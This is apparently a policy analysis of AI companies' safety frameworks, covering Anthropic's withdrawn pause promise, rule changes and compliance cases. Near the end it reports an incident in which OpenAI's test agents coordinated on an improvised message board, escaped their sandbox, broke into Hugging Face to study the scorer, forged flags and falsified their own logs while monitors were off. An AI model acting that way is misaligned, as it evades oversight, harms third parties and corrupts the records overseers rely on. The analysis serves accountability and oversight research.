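2. The pause may therefore fail to lower the total risk. It may even raise it, because the careful developer loses its ability to do useful safety research.
3. A company ought not to keep a promise to pause in those circumstances, and when the time comes it won't.
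4. Until then, the promise distorts the company's judgement of its own models.
5. The company should therefore replace it with promises that it can and will keep.

These steps are reasons to think a pause would be unwise, but none of them shows that Anthropic was unable to pause.

Anthropic came closest to claiming impossibility in its announcement of version 3.0, where it wrote that the safeguards for more capable models might be "outright impossible" without collective action. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible". But in the old policy Anthropic had firmly required only protection against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, and had written that more might be necessary. In May 2025 it had also called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". At that point it had hardly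 begun to define the safeguards for more capable models, so it had little basis for confidence either way.

### Would careless developers set the pace?

This is a forecast. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept the sentence when it revised the policy in July.

Experience at the lower levels gives some reason for optimism. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, and some other companies then built similar filters for questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows that a leading company can delay work on its best model for a few weeks and still release it.

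Karnofsky thinks the higher levels are different. He believes protecting weights against governments would take a pause of perhaps years, which some companies not far behind would treat as an opportunity. That is plausible, but the old footnote already covered it by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards once a rival had passed a threshold without them or was about to. The danger of careless rivals explains why the rule needed an exception, but not why Anthropic had to remove it.

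The rewritten policy differs most from the old one when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about rivals therefore used to keep Anthropic's safeguards in place, but now leaves it free to proceed.

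Anthropic could have drafted the new policy and kept it in reserve until the exception applied. Karnofsky didn't think this would have been obviously wrong, but he leaned against it, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans for what to work on. He also thought that when Anthropic used the exception, nobody would be alarmed, and other companies would learn that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

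Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. But Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a pause would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the biological risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results. A company that paused at this stage would be asking governments and competitors to act on a danger it could not yet demonstrate.

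### Does a lone pause lower the total risk?

Whether one company can promise to stop alone depends on the danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the closely related claim that a company can weaken its safeguards without adding to the total risk if a rival's equally capable model already has weaker ones.

They argue that for deliberate misuse, this is true only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards and may use the most famous one.

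The claim is weaker still for misaligned models. Suppose each company's model independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control. With one such model, the chance of at least one escape is 1%. With two it is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and with five it is about 4.9%. A company that holds back its own model lowers the chance by about one percentage point, whatever its rivals do.

To justify continuing in that case, Anthropic has to argue that its safety research lowers the risk from everyone's models by more than its own model adds, and that it could not do this research as well if it fell behind. This may be true, but it is much harder to establish than the claim that others will build dangerous models anyway, which is not enough on its own.

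Williams and colleagues also use an example from liability law. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines over a career, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each employer can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its contribution. Courts in some places would still hold all five liable, because otherwise five negligent employers could all avoid liability by blaming one another.

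### "We would not have paused anyway"

Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Williams and Freund had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is partly why the loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others.

They saw three options for the company. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

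Their verdict was still mixed. They had at first reacted rather negatively, and they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

The change did make Anthropic's commitments more honest, and the company made it before it had to choose, for any of its models, between keeping the promise and breaking it. But expecting to break a promise doesn't show that a company can't keep it. A borrower who doesn't intend to repay a loan can't claim on that basis that repayment is impossible. People ask for promises because they expect the other side to be tempted to break them later.

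Anthropic's executives were also predicting their own decisions, and they could have made themselves more likely to keep the promise. For example, they could have let the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide when a pause was necessary, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. That would not have resolved the worry about careless rivals, but it would have made the promise more believable.

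### The pressure on Anthropic's judgement

Karnofsky's account of work under the old policy is the best evidence for the change. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within about two years its models would cross the two highest thresholds, one for helping state weapons programmes and the other for dramatically accelerating AI research. If Anthropic had announced that a model had crossed either threshold, it would have had to pause or slow down. Karnofsky thought this could greatly damage the company with little benefit to the public.

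This explains the pressure he reported to find that the models were below the thresholds and that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough.

He also thinks the old policy stopped guiding people's work. The ASL-3 standard was demanding but achievable, and it got many departments to cooperate on making the models harder to jailbreak. The next level was so far out of reach that the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the full standard soon. Fuller objected to impossible rules for nearly the same reason.

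Karnofsky designed the replacement policy, so he has an interest in describing the old one as harmful. But his admission is more credible because it is awkward for Anthropic. It gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's earlier findings that its models were below the thresholds.

It is less clear that the pressure justified removing the promise. A company will always feel such pressure when it judges its own models and a bad result has serious consequences for it. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making those consequences less serious. It could instead have left them as they were and asked an outside evaluator to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

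The new policy doesn't completely remove the pressure either. A finding that a model is highly capable can still lead to a compulsory outside review, and to a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. The policy also gives Anthropic a new incentive to conclude that its competitors are careless if it wants to continue with a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

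OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception it can use when a rival builds dangerous models without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and then meet three conditions: no meaningful increase in the overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards that remain more protective than the rival's. It must also share information to support its claim about the safeguards.

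The clause drew immediate criticism. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought the clause signalled that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told them that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

These critics underrate the conditions. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even if a rival was only on track to pass a threshold and didn't commit Anthropic to staying more protective than that rival. It also handles doubt better than Anthropic's current policy, because if OpenAI can't confirm what a rival has done, its own safeguards stay in place.

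The conditions are hard to meet honestly. OpenAI would have to find out what the rival's model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how relaxing OpenAI's own safeguards would affect the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that in May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. A competitor's model is harder to assess, and companies often keep their safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons. If OpenAI takes the word "rigorously" seriously, it may never be able to use the clause, which would do no harm to safety. The risk is that it will use the clause on weak evidence.

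The promise to stay more protective is also weaker than it seems, because the comparison is with the most careless company. If a rival released a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy this condition with very few of its own. The only remaining constraint would be OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, took competitors' models into account in some way in their 2025 frameworks. Under Meta's version, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Suppose two companies with this rule release equally dangerous models, either of which would be enough for an attack. Each company can say that the attacker could have used the other's model, so neither model counts as critical, and both companies have followed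 their rules even if the attack happens.

### Promises one company can keep

A company could commit to a fixed delay as a middle course between an open-ended pause and no promise to pause. If a model crossed a threshold, for instance, the company could hold it back for 30 days while it informed the government and published its reasons. A careless rival would gain a month at most. The company could continue safety research on the model during the delay, which partly addresses Anthropic's worry about losing its ability to do such work.

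Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic could set a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its Roadmap, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. These commitments would cost relatively little and be easy to check.

For longer pauses, each company could promise to stop on condition that named competitors made the same promise and an independent body confirmed that they were keeping it. Crowdfunding works in a similar way, since backers pay only if enough other people pledge. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors already resembles such a promise, but Anthropic has to gather strong evidence about all of them by itself, and no one has the job of supplying it. If the companies agreed on an evaluator in advance, the condition would be possible to meet.

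A law that applied to every developer would solve the problem more directly, and Anthropic says outside governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument implies it should. Karnofsky answers that there is little political appetite for such rules. If he is right, a company that withdraws its promise to stop alone has even more reason to say what it would accept as a signal for developers to stop together.

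## Stability: how often and in which direction do the rules change?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, and it has since published four more versions. A rule is stable if it changes slowly enough for people to plan by it and to judge a company's conduct against it. Fuller considered laws that change too often closely related to retroactive laws, because both disadvantage people who acted on the old rule. If a hospital chooses an AI supplier in March because of a clause in its safety framework, and the supplier deletes the clause in April, the hospital no longer has the commitment on which it based its choice.

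How often a rule changes matters, but so do how much notice people get, who has to agree, and whether the new rule is stricter or looser. A town that changes its parking rules every month with two weeks' notice treats drivers better than one that changes them once a year without notice. For safety frameworks, the direction of the change matters most, because only a looser rule takes protection away from outsiders.

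### How long each version lasted

| Company | Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |
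| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | – |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
| | 3.1 | April 2026 | roughly 200 |

Anthropic's first four revisions came 222 days apart on average. The next four took it from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in 134 days, an average of 34 days apart. On 2 December 2026, 147 days after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic still listed it as current.

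The frequency of Anthropic's checks suggests how long a version of its policy needs to last. The company publishes regular Risk Reports and, about once a year, commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer covering all of 2026 would have to apply six versions, two of which lasted 27 days each. The August Risk Report has a section with five headings to explain what had changed in the policy since the previous report.

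Some of these changes were routine corrections after a complete rewrite. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that the threshold for automated research could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the meaning within 37 days. OpenAI's text has been far more stable and, as of 5 December 2026, had gone 599 days without a revision. But its readers have known since August that a revision is coming, without knowing when or what it will change, which makes the current text hard to plan around.

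### Which way the changes went

A change loosens a rule if some model, or some conduct by the company, would have triggered a duty under the old text but not under the new one. It tightens the rule if the reverse is true. Many changes do both, and some do neither. The table applies this test to the main changes Anthropic made after version 3.0 and those in Google's version 3.1.

| Version | Change | Direction |
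|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.1 | Anthropic compares AI progress with its estimate of progress without AI's help, instead of with the pace of 2018–2024 | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.1 | Anthropic states that it may pause even where the policy doesn't require it | Neutral: it was already free to |
| Anthropic 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightening |
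| Anthropic 3.3 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.4 | AI progress must also be double the fastest pace seen before AI contributed much to research | Loosening |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists | Tightening |
| Anthropic 3.4 | At least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance, see the full Risk Report | Loosening |
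| Anthropic 3.4 | A Risk Report may leave out models released in the 30 days before publication | Loosening |
| Google 3.1 | Google fully reassesses an improved model only if the improvement could undermine its safety case | Loosening |
| Google 3.1 | Google singles out high-risk internal uses instead of large-scale ones | Mainly tightening |
| Google 3.1 | Google counts versions built on the same original training run as one model | Neutral |

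Anthropic's weapons threshold, for example, changed in both directions. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed it by being able to "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model has to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, which is harder. But the weapon now only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19, which is easier. Anthropic's log describes the change as tracking "the threat model of concern" better. That may well be right, but the description doesn't show readers that the threshold moved in both directions.

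The log also omits a change that loosened the rules. Under version 3.1, Anthropic had to cover an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model posed significant new risks of any kind that the policy tracks, including weapons. By version 3.4, it had to do so only for risks from misalignment and automated research. The change may be sensible, but Anthropic doesn't mention it in any of the log entries in between. In the most closely related entry, it writes that it "refines" its approach to updates on individual models. Anthropic does publish a marked-up comparison with each of these versions, so a patient reader could find the change.

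Counting the changes in the table would be misleading because they differ so much in importance. One of them, for example, affects when several of Anthropic's other duties begin.

### Three definitions of one threshold

Compulsory outside review and Anthropic's conditional promises to delay both depend on the company's threshold for automated research. That threshold refers to a doubling of AI progress, which Anthropic defined in three different ways between February and July 2026.

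In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1 replaced the 2018–2024 pace with an estimate of how fast progress would be today without significant help from AI. Whether this made the threshold easier or harder to reach depends on the estimate. Anthropic's website called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the policy's change log acknowledged "some substantive changes".

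The July change clearly loosened the rules. Suppose the effective scale of AI used to grow 9-fold a year. Without AI's help, growth would now have slowed to 3-fold, but AI's help keeps it at 9-fold. A 9-fold increase is two successive 3-fold increases, so progress is double what it would be without AI, as version 3.1 required. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so it does not meet the extra comparison in version 3.4. Anthropic also used to ask whether the trend *could* lead to even greater acceleration, and now asks whether it *seems likely* to.

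Anthropic gave a respectable reason for the change. It wants the threshold to mark when AI starts to improve itself at a runaway pace, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the pace may stay level. The timing is more awkward, because the new wording took effect on 8 July and the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as they stood a week later, on 15 July.

METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Any trend that meets the July wording also meets the wording it replaced, so it is at least as plausible that the models had crossed the older threshold. Outsiders can't conclude more than that, because Anthropic has not published enough of its data.

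Then, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The July change therefore delayed the finding by about four months at most, and possibly not at all. METR reviewed the August report anyway, so the public lost little. If Anthropic had wanted to avoid a review, the same change could have mattered a lot.

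### Who can change the rules

Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a real check, because the proposers can't adopt a change alone. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop and release models, so one of the two people who can propose changing a rule may have found it inconvenient when making such a decision.

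Since April 2026 Anthropic has needed the trust's approval to appoint an outside reviewer, but it only has to consult the trust before changing the threshold that determines when a review is compulsory. The trustees therefore could not veto a change that removed the need for a review, though they have some indirect influence because they choose some of the directors who vote on such changes.

OpenAI's CEO can loosen a rule in the *Preparedness Framework* without a board vote, and the board can only reverse the decision afterwards.

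Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to give notice before changing its rules. Anthropic can announce a change and apply it on the same day. OpenAI's only deadline, in its newer, legal framework, is for publishing its reasons after a change. Outsiders therefore learn of a looser rule only once it is in force, and can then only ask the company to reverse it.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that promises to pause had been changing in one direction across the industry. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual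 ones confidential.

Its summary was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own when they approached a danger threshold. The details differ from company to company:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with conditions that depend on its competitors.
- OpenAI left room to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves carelessly.
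- Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta had also retreated, though the institute's summary does not explain how.

This heading covers two very unequal changes, since OpenAI still promises to halt development at the Critical level, while Anthropic removed its promise. The panel still graded Anthropic's safety framework as a whole the highest of the four, at B-minus, ahead of those of OpenAI (C-plus), Google DeepMind (C) and Meta (C-minus).

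The institute's summary and Axios also attributed the finding to more people than the detailed discussion did. The detailed discussion attributes the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to "one reviewer". It also attributes to one reviewer the judgement that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The summary attributes the finding to "reviewers", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* attributes it to the panel. Axios also noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Readers can still check the finding by comparing the old and new texts, but it is weaker evidence of expert agreement than the headline suggests.

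The panel did not treat revision as bad in itself. The institute credited Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, and Meta with describing risks in more detail. But a company can broaden its framework while weakening its promises over the same few years.

Five months after the index came out, on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company did this without amending its policy. A company can evidently hold back its models without having promised to, but if Anthropic had made a promise, outsiders would have known beforehand what would start and end the pause.

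### The case for letting rules change

Anthropic has always called its policy a "living document", and its experience with the first version helps explain why. In 2023 it committed to a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. It also found that the schedule had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, so it extended the interval to six months. Keeping the old schedule for the sake of stability would have continued to produce worse evidence.

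Evidence can also lead a company to do more. By February 2026, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

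This suggests a rough check on the argument from evidence. If companies revise their rules because they are learning, some revisions should make the rules stricter and others looser. Anthropic's changes since version 3.0 seem to fit that pattern, as do Google's. The changes to the pledges to pause do not, because all four companies moved in the same direction. They may all have learned the same thing about how hard it is to stop alone, but competition would also produce this result. Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise was about competitors, not new evidence that its models were safer than it had thought.

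The three-day delay shows how the two motives can mix. Anthropic had good reasons for a longer interval, but if a company relaxes a deadline each time it misses one, its deadlines don't constrain it.

### Notice periods and bars on late loosening

A framework's content can change while the procedure for changing it stays the same. Parliaments often amend statutes, but people can still plan because they know who votes on an amendment and when it takes effect. A company could offer similar predictability by adopting a stricter procedure for changes that loosen its rules.

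US federal agencies must usually publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but rules that relieve a restriction are exempt. The delay protects the people an agency regulates, who don't need time to prepare for more freedom. When an AI company loosens a rule it set for itself, the company gains the freedom, and outsiders need time to prepare. So the exemption should be reversed for safety frameworks. A company could tighten a rule at once but would have to publish a looser one at least 30 days before using it.

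If Anthropic had followed this procedure in July, its new threshold wording would have taken effect on 7 August. The August Risk Report, which described the company's models as of 15 July, would have had to apply the old wording. Anthropic could have added that it thought the old wording was mistaken, and readers would have seen the result under both wordings.

A month's notice alone can't stop a company from loosening a rule to avoid a problem it foresees more than a month ahead. For most thresholds, the company could also promise not to loosen a rule for a model once testing of that model has begun. This would have kept Anthropic's first ASL-3 model under the old insider rule, because its testing had begun before the rule changed. The promise wouldn't work for the automated research threshold, because Anthropic measures the pace of progress across all its models and assesses it more or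 less continuously. For that threshold, the company could promise that a looser definition will first apply to the Risk Report after next, so that nobody drafting the current report could benefit from it.

Companies could reasonably object that a rule may turn out to be harmful, for instance if it delays a model that defenders urgently need to repair software flaws. An emergency exception could deal with this if it required published reasons and approval from the board and, at Anthropic, the trust. They could also object that advance notice of weaker security might help thieves, though Anthropic already publishes such changes on the day they take effect.

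Deciding which changes count as loosening would be harder, since companies tend to describe such changes as clarifications. The company could settle this by asking whether any model would have triggered a duty under the old text but not under the new one. If so, the notice period would apply, even if the change also made the rule stricter in other ways. Under this test, the July threshold and the new weapons threshold would have needed notice, but the trust's new powers would not.

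Anthropic already accepts a mild version of the idea for its Roadmap goals, which it tries not to lower merely because it can't reach them, and it keeps good records of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the full wording of the goal on attacking Anthropic's own safeguards, the date Anthropic set it, the target of 1 January 2027, and the date Anthropic reported success, 19 October 2026. Anthropic accepts no such restraint on the policy itself, which contains firmer commitments than the Roadmap. After finding in November that it has met the threshold for automated research, Anthropic could raise that threshold in a version 3.5 and apply the new one on the day of publication, if the board agreed.

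## Congruence: did the companies do what their frameworks said?

Once Fuller's King Rex had a stable and readable code, he judged cases as though it didn't exist. Fuller called congruence the most complex of his eight tests. A legislature can make a statute public by printing it, but congruence depends on everyone who later applies it. The causes of failure he lists include honest misreading, bribery, prejudice, indifference, stupidity and the desire for power. Even a conscientious official has to interpret a rule before following it, so disputes about whether officials followed a rule often become disputes about what its wording means.

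Fuller wrote that in the United States, judges have the main job of holding officials to the declared law. They have practice at it and work in public, and rights such as cross-examination and appeal help them. But he also saw drawbacks in relying on courts alone. A court can correct an abuse only if the injured person is willing to sue and can afford to, and he thought courts had done little to control lawless police.

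A safety framework has no court of its own, and often nobody outside the company is in a position to decide whether it kept its rules. The known cases differ mainly in how much outsiders can establish:

- A company sometimes admits that it broke a rule, or the dates leave it no room to deny it.
- Sometimes the main facts are public, but the company and its critics disagree about whether they amount to a breach.
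- Much of what companies promise concerns conduct that outsiders can't observe.

### Anthropic's reported lapses and xAI's missed deadline

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it also reported several ways it had not met the letter of version 1.0. It had finished a round of tests three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its provisional tests. It also said that in some tests its staff might have got slightly better performance from the models by using standard techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

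The last of these matters most, because a test that underestimates a model can miss a threshold, while a three-day delay seldom changes a result. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, since its models were still well short of the thresholds. It explained what it had done and why, which is the first stage of accountability in Bovens's sense, but no outside body questioned the explanation. The main consequences were that Anthropic set itself a looser schedule and promised to track its compliance better.

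xAI's lapse was simpler. The Seoul commitments called for a published framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. What xAI published that month was a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months late. The draft had promised a revision within three months, and TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had let that date pass without comment.

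xAI therefore never quite admitted the breach, but it could hardly have disputed it, because anyone with a calendar can check a deadline. The delay had a practical effect too. xAI released Grok 4 in July, when outsiders still had only the draft to compare it with.

### A promise kept in May 2025

Companies also keep promises that are burdensome to them. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, so its policy required it to act as though the model had.

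Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous questions about weapons and introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. This is good evidence of congruence because the rule was already in place, the test results were ambiguous, and the company chose the more demanding option.

The example has two flaws. Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, so it complied with an easier rule than the one in force at the start of the month. And in August 2026 it disclosed the gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised in its policy to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. If the originals did not have this gap, Anthropic unknowingly broke that promise for as long as the promise and the gap overlapped. Compliance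 on the day a company introduces a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard still works a year later.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The most serious disputed case is an attack by AI models that began during an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant them to work separately. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and the model that led the attack, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

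Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. The agents used a message board they had improvised inside a service for installing software, and they reached the internet through flaws in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that users had left exposed.

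OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that most of these attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

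Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a concern for any safeguard that relies on logs.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed the software service. The security team rebuilt it without knowing what the board meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask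 whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. Their investigation covered how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI responded to the incident. Their report is therefore strong evidence about what happened, but it is not enough to determine whether OpenAI followed its framework.

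### Were the safeguards for a High model in place?

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High. In February, during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had argued that the requirement also depends on whether a model has long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the model behind the hack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

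Johnson's point about autonomy is hard to rebut, because OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction, and its agents had just carried out such an attack over several days.

OpenAI has conceded most of the facts about the safeguards. In its first announcement of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing hacking ability. In August it added that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, did not run on these tests, though they covered most of its staff's use of coding agents. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring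 was missing because the company had underestimated the model.

The meaning of "deployment" remains in dispute. OpenAI can argue that testing a model is not deploying it, since its framework generally treats tests as happening before deployment. OpenAI made a similar distinction on 18 August, when it wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs. It has a weaker case that the ExploitGym runs were not "large-scale", because METR counted tens of thousands of agents in them.

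The defence is more convincing for removing refusals than for leaving out monitoring. A model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, so the test needed a version without refusals. That version could still have been monitored, because a monitor that only raises an alarm would not have lowered the score. The danger listed in this row of the framework is also a model that gets past sandboxes and monitoring, which is at least as likely in a hacking test as in ordinary office use.

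OpenAI might also say that it did have a safeguard, the sandbox. The framework lists restricted system design among the ways to show that a misaligned model can't do severe harm, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. But OpenAI also makes a promise that the experts quoted by Fortune did not raise. If it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether they are sufficient. An agent on the internet in late May was such evidence, and so was the trouble with the software service in July. The security team did make repairs, but by OpenAI's own account the people leading the response did not know about the message board, so they can't have reviewed whether the sandbox still kept agents apart.

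OpenAI has a defensible reading of one word in the duty attached to High. Its case is weaker on the duty to review failing safeguards, though it could reply that the clause concerns safeguards for deployed models. OpenAI has acknowledged that early signals should have led to a faster response, but it has not described the delay as a breach of its framework.

### Had the models already reached Critical?

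If either model had reached Critical, the framework would have required a halt on development. Several experts told Fortune in July that the threshold appeared to have been met. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria, and Johnson said a plain reading would give the same answer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network was more careful, saying that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

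The framework's two descriptions of Critical fit the incident well in places and badly in others:

| What the threshold requires | Evidence that the models met it | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for unknown flaws | Agents found and used several, at OpenAI and at Hugging Face | Little |
| Exploits "of all severity levels" | Some gave agents administrator control over groups of servers | Johnson notes that this might require a deeper kind of flaw, in the core of an operating system |
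| "Many" hardened critical systems | Agents got into parts of two companies' infrastructure | Two companies may not be "many", and a site for sharing AI models may not be "critical" |
| Or a novel attack strategy against hardened targets | OpenAI called the incident unprecedented | Agents got in partly with credentials that users had exposed |
| Only a high-level goal, with no human help | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | Little |

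The table leaves out a further difficulty, which is that OpenAI wrote the threshold for what "a model" can do, but hundreds of agents carried out this attack together. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, so OpenAI could say that no single agent showed Critical ability. But a threshold that ignored teams of agents would miss much of the danger, because a criminal with access to the model could also run hundreds of copies. The framework also requires OpenAI to test models with the best supporting software available.

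OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the Critical level. On 7 August it stated that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not name the research model that led the attack, and did not rate it in its August account of the incident. When OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model in September, it implied that the research model had not reached Critical, but it published no reasons.

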